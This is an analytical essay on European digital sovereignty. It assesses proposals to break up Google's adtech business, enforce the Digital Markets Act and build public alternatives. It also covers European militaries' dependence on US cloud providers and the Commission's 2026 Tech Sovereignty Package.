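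A European order would also be difficult in practice, because Google runs its buying tools, selling tools and exchange as a single worldwide system and the order would cover only part of it. The Trump administration has threatened tariffs over EU action against American tech companies. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's top competition official, says the case would be hard regardless of relations with Washington.

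A September 2025 Financial Times article, *Competition law won't break up Big Tech*, argued that little was likely to change even though every major US tech company had faced legal action in the previous six years. Events since then support that view. US enforcers have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up a big technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. These failures are a serious problem for a programme whose first step is to break up such companies.

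Supporters of a break-up reply that authorities have broken up companies before. The Balanced Economy Project's *On the Brink-ema of the Break Up* points to the US government's break-up of AT&T in 1984 and to European energy companies that had to separate their pipelines from their supply businesses. It suggests selling Google's publisher tools and exchange as one company and requiring Google to send its advertisers' bids to rival exchanges as well.

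The 1984 breakup of AT&T is a much better precedent than the 1956 patent licences that Crider cites, because it was a divestiture. Loyens & Loeff, a law firm, counts only two earlier instances of structural remedies in EU antitrust, a recycling case and the energy cases against ENI and RWE. The energy cases are less encouraging than AT&T because both companies had offered to sell their networks to settle. The Commission would be trying something new if it forced a sale on a company determined to resist.

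### Would another giant take Google's place?

Albergotti (2026), technology editor of the news site Semafor, makes a different objection in *Breaking up Google could have handed more power to other monopolies*. He compares antitrust to squeezing a balloon, because reducing one company's power can increase another's. His example is the e-book market, which Amazon ended up dominating after the US government stopped Apple and the big publishers from fixing prices. He argues that if Google had to give up Android, which it offers for free, cheap phones would cost more and Apple would gain.

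The e-book case was about price-fixing, not a break-up, but it shows that action against one giant can help another. The argument is strong for Android but weaker for adtech, where AdX's direct rivals include much smaller companies such as Index Exchange and PubMatic, and where a regulator could refuse to let Amazon or Microsoft buy the business. It deserves more weight in AI, because separating Google's chip design from the rest of the company might mainly help Nvidia.

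Albergotti would rather fund university research and give start-ups grants and tax breaks. Crider supports public investment too, but thinks a dominant company can smother whatever that investment produces.

### Enforcing the Digital Markets Act

The "enforce" step relies mainly on the DMA. Crider and Berjon give two examples of companies that they say have flouted it:

- **Apple's App Store fees.** Apple takes a commission of up to 30 per cent on many app purchases. The DMA doesn't cap the commission, but it does require Apple to let developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.
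- **Meta's "pay or OK".** Meta asked Facebook and Instagram users either to pay a monthly fee or to accept tracking for advertising.

The Commission had already fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million over these practices in April 2025, shortly before the article came out but more than a year after the rules took effect.

Crider and Berjon blame a "skeleton crew of 80", and point out that the city of Brussels has twice as many people enforcing parking rules. That comparison is little help in judging how many people the job needs. A better measure is the number of staff per company, which would be about eleven for each of the seven gatekeepers, all of which can afford as many lawyers as they like.

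Their complaint that fines are like parking tickets fits the latest big fine even better than the adtech one. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million after finding that Google Search ranked Google's own services, such as flight and hotel listings, above those of competitors. The fine was 0.13 per cent of annual turnover for a breach lasting 28 months, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026). The DMA allows fines of up to 10 per cent, about 77 times as much. The US still opened a trade investigation the next day.

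Crider and Berjon argue that the public would back a tougher line. They cite a YouGov survey in which strong majorities in Germany, France and Spain wanted the EU to enforce its digital laws even if this upset Donald Trump. Among Germans with a view, 63 per cent thought enforcement was too relaxed. That figure excludes people with no opinion. If they made up 40 per cent of those asked, for instance, the 63 per cent would be only 38 per cent of everyone. It is also fairly easy to accept upsetting Trump when answering a survey, and support might fall if the question mentioned tariffs on German cars.

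### How far the DMA reaches into cloud and AI

The DMA covers cloud computing, but a provider has to follow its rules only after the Commission designates it as a gatekeeper for that service. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, aiming to finish in about a year. Without a designation, the DMA does not address the cloud dependence that is central to Crider's argument about AI.

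The DMA does not treat AI models as a separate category, so it reaches AI mainly where it meets a service that already has obligations, such as a search engine or a phone's operating system. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open Android to competing AI services and to share search data with rivals, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026). Both AI chatbots and search engines qualify for the data. They get daily records for five years at cost-based prices, and Google failed in its attempt to remove more than 90 per cent of the unique queries, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*.

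Search records can help a chatbot find the right web page for a question about today's news, though they may do little to improve a model's reasoning. For a European AI company, this order is probably worth more than an adtech break-up would be.

### What an adtech break-up would change in AI

Selling Google's adtech business would leave its cloud, chips, AI models and search engine together in one company. Adtech brings in only about 8 per cent of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent. Google could also spend the proceeds on data centres.

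Jason Kint, who heads a publishers' trade body, argues that the real value to Google is the data it gets from seeing every side of the auction, rather than the revenue. He says Google uses this data to strengthen its other businesses. A sale would cut off much of that data. This could weaken Google's hold on advertising, including any advertising it sells alongside AI answers, but would do little to reduce its ability to build models.

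Newspapers would probably earn more from each advertisement in a fairer auction, but that would not restore the traffic they lose to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. Publishers have complained to the Commission about these summaries and say that traffic falls by more than 34 per cent when one appears. The Commission's July fine over Google Search did not cover AI Overviews.

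A successful sale would have a larger effect as a precedent, because it would show that Europe can separate parts of an American technology company. Crider also wants Europe to do this in cloud, but the Commission would first have to prove an abuse in that market. In adtech, it took more than four years to get from opening an investigation to a fine.

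## Public-interest alternatives and Europe's dependence on US cloud firms

"Build" is the third and least developed step in Crider's programme. Her article with Berjon proposes shared services in search and social media, greater investment, and using money recovered from the tech giants. It leaves open who would own the services, what they would cost and who would choose what to fund.

Sharing might work for search, for example. A search engine needs an index of the web, which is very expensive to build but cheap to share. Several small European companies could use one index and compete on how they rank the results.

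The source of the money is less clear. The adtech fine, the Google Search fine and the DMA fines on Apple and Meta add up to about €4.1 billion, and companies can appeal for years. In 2024 the EU's highest court ordered Apple to pay €13 billion in back taxes, which Crider welcomed as a victory for the Commission, but that money went to Ireland, not to a European technology fund.

Crider said on Computer Says Maybe that she doesn't want the state to build "team data centers", because there are already plenty of data centres, though she thinks some services might need "a tech equivalent of a library". She expects the alternatives to run on very little money at first, and hopes that Europeans will put up with some inconvenience out of patriotism. She also doubts that even a couple of billion would be enough while the dominant companies keep their choke points.

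Her main texts contain no plan for public compute or for a European AI model, and a shoestring doesn't buy many Nvidia chips. It isn't clear, for instance, whether her objection to state data centres covers a public supercomputer like France's Jean Zay. The Commission has fewer doubts. It is investing €30 billion in computing capacity and has invited bids for AI data centres, according to Kuiper (2026), in *To compute or not to compute?*

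### Rewilding the internet

Crider took the idea of "rewilding" from Farrell and Berjon's *We Need To Rewild The Internet*. In conservation, rewilding means restoring a whole ecosystem and then letting it run itself, instead of protecting one species at a time.

Farrell and Berjon think a few companies grew rich on the internet's variety and then removed it. They compare this to forestry in late 18th-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, which made timber easier to count and sell. The first crop made fortunes, but the next trees were weak and fell to storms, insects and disease.

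They also distinguish redundancy from diversity. In 2001 a freight train caught fire in a tunnel under Baltimore. The phone company WorldCom had spread its traffic over several fibre networks in case one failed, but all of those networks ran through that tunnel. A ministry that keeps copies of its files in two Microsoft data centres has the same problem, since one order from Washington could affect both.

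Farrell and Berjon want to break up some search and social media services, make others work with competitors' software, and put a levy on search engines. Browsers such as Firefox depend largely on payments from Google for making it the default search engine, so banning those payments could ruin Google's browser rivals. The levy would replace that income. This is a more concrete funding plan than anything Crider has offered. Farrell and Berjon also list AI companies among the things to diversify, but don't explain how.

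Crider quotes Farrell and Berjon's most aggressive line, about "razing to the ground the structures that block out light", but doesn't mention their example of failed rewilding. In the 1980s the Dutch government began rewilding about 20 square miles of reclaimed land near Amsterdam with cattle and ponies. There were no predators, and a planned corridor to another reserve was never built. The animals multiplied until many starved, and from 2018 the authorities culled them. Farrell and Berjon conclude that the reserve was too small and too isolated. Their conclusion is close to Crider's argument that a subsidised start-up can't grow if monopolies surround it, but the example is also a warning about how badly experts can misjudge a system they are trying to redesign.

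Diversity also has a downside, because concentration has made the internet faster and more efficient, as Farrell and Berjon accept. Customers enjoy that benefit every year, not just at first.

### Eurosky

Eurosky, a non-profit social media project, is the nearest thing to a working example. Its co-leader Sherif Elsayed-Ali is a senior fellow at FOTI, and Escritt, reporting for Reuters, lists Berjon among the participants. Eurosky launched its first services in November 2025 on the AT Protocol, the open system behind the social network Bluesky. The protocol separates a person's account from the app that displays it, so users can change apps without losing their posts and followers. Eurosky stores the accounts in Europe and offers start-ups a shared moderation system so they don't each have to build one.

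Elsayed-Ali told Reuters that four European governments had given initial backing, but would not name them. The secrecy is awkward for a project that promises public-interest infrastructure.

He also connected social media to AI, which Crider mostly does not do in her writing on social media. Eurosky's *EU entrepreneurs launch social media infrastructure to liberate Europe from US tech* (2025) quotes his estimate that Big Tech receives about €25 billion a year from social media advertising and another €25 billion from search advertising. He said these "old monopolies" are fuelling new ones in cloud and AI. Advertising profits do help Google and Meta pay for data centres, but the argument applies much less to Amazon and Microsoft, which have other large businesses to draw on.

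### Who runs Europe's military clouds?

FOTI's April 2026 study covered the 27 EU countries and the UK. FOTI used national news reports and procurement notices for contracts worth more than €143,000. It also searched defence ministry websites for the word "cloud" and the names of the main US providers, as Desmarais describes. It found that 23 of the 28 countries seemed to rely on US technology, and that Microsoft alone supplied 19.

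| Risk of a cut-off | Basis for the rating | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| High (16) | Defence systems depend directly on US firms, or on technology that may not work without them | Nordic and Baltic: Denmark, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania. Central and south-eastern: Germany, Poland, Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania, Croatia, Slovenia. Western: UK, Ireland, Portugal |
| Medium (7) | A European contractor supplies the cloud but builds it on US technology | Belgium, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Spain |
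| Lower (1) | The ministry has moved towards open-source software | Austria |
| No rating (4) | Too little public information | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Malta, Sweden |

Excluding the four unrated countries, the result is 23 out of 24. FOTI calls its estimate conservative because many defence contracts are secret.

The count may well be too low, but the ratings are weak evidence of how much damage a cut-off would do. A procurement notice can show that a ministry pays Microsoft without showing whether the software handles holiday requests or air defence, or whether the ministry has a backup that works without it. A mailing-list post by antonio, in *Cloud Defence, an exposed European flank*, reproduces the study's list of providers. Denmark, Finland and Slovenia all use SitaWare, a Danish battlefield command system, as well as Microsoft. If SitaWare can run without Microsoft's cloud, losing Microsoft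 would disrupt their headquarters more than their troops.

The distinction between high and medium risk is also unclear. Germany and Luxembourg both get Google's technology through domestic providers, Germany through BWI, its armed forces' own IT company, and Luxembourg through Clarence. Yet Germany is rated high risk and Luxembourg medium, perhaps because Germany also uses Microsoft. Malta is one of the four countries without a rating, although the list gives Microsoft and Amazon as its providers.

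Austria's armed forces reportedly moved 16,000 workstations off Microsoft Office, and the defence ministry is adopting the open-source Nextcloud and LibreOffice. This shows that a military can replace its office software, but Austria is neutral and outside NATO, so it has less need than Poland to share systems with American forces. The Netherlands may be a better test, because its defence ministry is working with the Dutch telecoms company KPN and France's Thales on a cloud without US providers. The European Defence Agency wants a military data-sharing platform free of US dependencies by 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech 'kill switch' risks undermining majority of EU defence systems* (2026).

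### How a cut-off would work

Lawfare's *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026) distinguishes two powers that accounts of the study treat as one. The kill switch is the power to stop a service, through sanctions or export controls. The long arm is the power to make a US company hand over data that it holds abroad, for example under the CLOUD Act. They require different defences. If a ministry encrypts its files and keeps the only key, Microsoft can't read them for the US government, but it can still close the account. A spare copy in Vienna keeps the files available if the account is closed, but Microsoft can still hand over the original.

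Suppose that Washington imposed sanctions on a European defence ministry:

1. The sanctions would forbid American companies to serve the ministry.
2. If the ministry used an ordinary cloud, the provider would close its accounts. The ministry could lose its software and data the same day.
3. If it used a sovereign cloud that ran US software in a local data centre, the system would carry on at first. But the American supplier would have to stop sending updates and giving technical support.
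4. The software licences would then expire. FOTI's Tobias Bacherle cites a Swedish estimate that this could take up to 30 days.
5. Even if the software kept running, the supplier would no longer repair newly discovered security flaws, and a military network is an obvious target for hackers.

Some sovereign clouds are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to the provider's worldwide network. An air gap prevents the provider from switching the system off remotely. The system still needs updates, as the study points out in a passage quoted in *Europe's armed forces are too reliant on US cloud providers, report finds* (Sawers, 2026).

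Crider calls these products "sovereign-washing". The term is fair when a company advertises local control but means only that the data stays in Germany. But a month's warning is useful, since a ministry could at least copy its data and move its most urgent systems. The protection would last much longer if the European operator had the source code, the right to change it and enough engineers who understood it. Buyers should ask for those things, because a product can be sold as "sovereign" without them.

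Europe's dependence on US cloud firms also creates a risk that the US government could access its data. At a French Senate hearing in 2025, Microsoft would not guarantee that EU data was safe from such access.

### Maxar and the court

Crider says that the threat is no longer theoretical, and offers two precedents.

In March 2025, after President Trump's public argument with President Zelensky, Ukraine lost access to satellite images from the American company Maxar. Maxar said that the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in a programme through which Washington shares images it has bought. Dawn (2026) likewise describes Washington as withholding the images. This was more like ending a donation than cutting off a paying customer, although the distinction made little difference to Ukrainian soldiers who needed the images.

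The second precedent is closer to Crider's fear. After Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Khan lost his Microsoft email account. Crider says Microsoft blocked it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped serving the court as a whole, and both statements can be true. But Crider exaggerated when she said on the podcast that the court "just cannot operate", because it continued to hold hearings that year.

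The Khan case shows that US sanctions can cut an official in Europe off from an American service. Neither case shows that Washington would do this to an ally's army. That would be an extraordinary step, and Washington could probably take it only once, because every other European customer would start looking for a new provider. But the threat alone might be useful to Washington, because a government that knows its army could lose its software has a reason to give way in a dispute about tariffs or Greenland.

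For AI, there is now a better precedent than either of Crider's. Meyers (2026) reports in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* that by early July 2026 the US government had prohibited Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable and Mythos models, for fear that the models would be used in cyberattacks. Europe had done nothing to provoke the restriction, which covered allies along with everyone else. An air-gapped data centre would not have helped a European company that had built its product on one of those models.

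### Cost, quality and delay

European defence officials told the Financial Times that the continent's cloud and AI technology is eight to ten years behind America's, and that replacing US systems quickly could create new vulnerabilities, according to IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026). The F-35 fighter also relies on US digital infrastructure.

The figure can't be literally right for AI models. Nobody had a large language model ten years before these comments, and Mistral's models are far better than anything from 2018. The estimate is more believable for the wide range of services that Amazon and Microsoft offer on their clouds, but a ministry doesn't need all of them to send email and store documents. Airbus is moving some key applications from Amazon to Scaleway, a French provider, so at least one demanding customer thinks European services are good enough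 for part of its work.

The argument about cost is less settled. CEPA's *A Tech Recipe for Europe* argues that breaking completely with American clouds would delay modernisation and raise costs, and recommends using them under strict European rules. European providers say they can match US prices for comparable services, according to RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*. Much of the expertise comes from people with ties to the industry. Amazon's cloud business supported *European Cloud Adoption for National Security*, a longer RUSI study that calls the cloud a strategic asset, though its author says the research was independent.

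Crider replies that "the goal is not immediate or total replacement" but resilience, so that critical services can "weather a storm". This is much easier to defend than total replacement. Suppose moving everything to a European cloud costs a ministry an extra €20 million a year, and a cut-off would do €2 billion of damage. The move is worth it if the chance of a cut-off is above 1 per cent a year. If the ministry moves only its most important systems, for €4 million a year, and this prevents €1.5 billion of the damage, the move is worth it if the chance is above about 0.27 per cent.

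However, it weakens the connection between "build" and "break", because a government can buy a backup for its most important systems without waiting for anyone to break up Amazon.

### What the Commission has proposed

On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented a Tech Sovereignty Package. It contains two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act, as well as strategies for open-source software and for digital technology in energy. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one aim was to ensure "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

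The cloud act would create four levels of assurance for public-sector cloud services:

- **Level 1** requires the provider to keep data in the EU.
- **Level 2** adds audits and measures to limit foreign control.
- **Level 3** excludes foreign control and sets requirements for EU staff.
- **Level 4** requires full European development and control.

Each government would decide how sensitive its own systems are and choose the matching level. The Commission could approve some non-EU countries, allowing their providers to qualify up to level 3. Meyers, writing for the Centre for European Reform, expects the US to be approved. If it is, American sovereign clouds of the kind Crider criticises could compete for everything except the top level.

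The Commission estimates that the act would close between 1 and 10 per cent of government cloud contracts to non-EU firms. Meyers notes that member states have agreements worth at least €10.8 billion with the large American cloud firms. Between 1 and 10 per cent of that sum would be €108 million to €1.08 billion, in a European cloud market that should reach €200 billion by 2028.

European firms might struggle to win even that. To qualify for the most sensitive contracts, they would have to show that no foreign company controls the development or maintenance of any of their software, and few could do so without a lot of work. Meyers thinks the large American providers may find most of the other rules easier to meet than small European providers would. He also warns that governments may favour national suppliers, which would leave Europe with many small cloud providers and no large one.

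The act would give Crider some of what she wants. It would use public procurement to create demand for European providers, and it treats dependence as a risk in its own right. But it would not break up any companies. *The Missing Ingredient for European Tech Sovereignty*, an Open Markets Institute essay published by Project Syndicate, calls the package a step in the right direction that will fall short unless the EU also curbs market concentration.

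Another part of the act is hard to reconcile with Crider's 2024 essay, in which she complained about the water and electricity that data centres already use. The Commission wants to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years, with faster permits and about €200 billion of mostly private investment. If American companies build much of the new capacity, Europe could remain just as dependent on them.

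The package is still a proposal that the European Parliament and the member states have to negotiate, and Lawfare noted in July that the rules were still being written. Governments also don't always buy the technology they promote. In December 2025, France's domestic intelligence agency extended its deal with Palantir, the American data company, while the French government was promoting European alternatives.

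### European or public?

Replacing an American monopoly with a European one would deal with the kill switch, but it wouldn't necessarily make the service better for its users. Open Future's *Fostering plurality integrity and safety in digital public spaces* (2026) makes this point about social media, where dominant platforms profit from surveillance and manipulation. A platform in Berlin funded by targeted advertising would have the same reasons to keep people scrolling as one in California.

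Open-source software isn't a complete answer. Krewer (2025), in *Looking for an Exit*, argues that publicly funded open projects have more often strengthened the large platforms, which have the money to build these projects into their own products. Talk of sovereignty can also work against the laws Crider wants to enforce. Rights groups say politicians are using it to justify weakening the EU's data protection law and AI Act, according to *Can Europe Build Digital Sovereignty While Safeguarding Its Rights Legacy* in Tech Policy Press.

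The Commission faced a small version of this choice in June 2026, when it moved its social media profiles to W Social. The blog post *The European Commission falls for openness theater by working with W Social* calls this "a terrible decision" and points to Eurosky, which is non-profit, fully open source and keeps all its data in the EU.

Crider wants an alternative that is "public spirited", but the procurement rule she suggests, a preference for local providers, would reward companies for where they are based. A rule that required open standards and let customers switch providers cheaply would do more for the public, because it would also bind a French or German company that became dominant.
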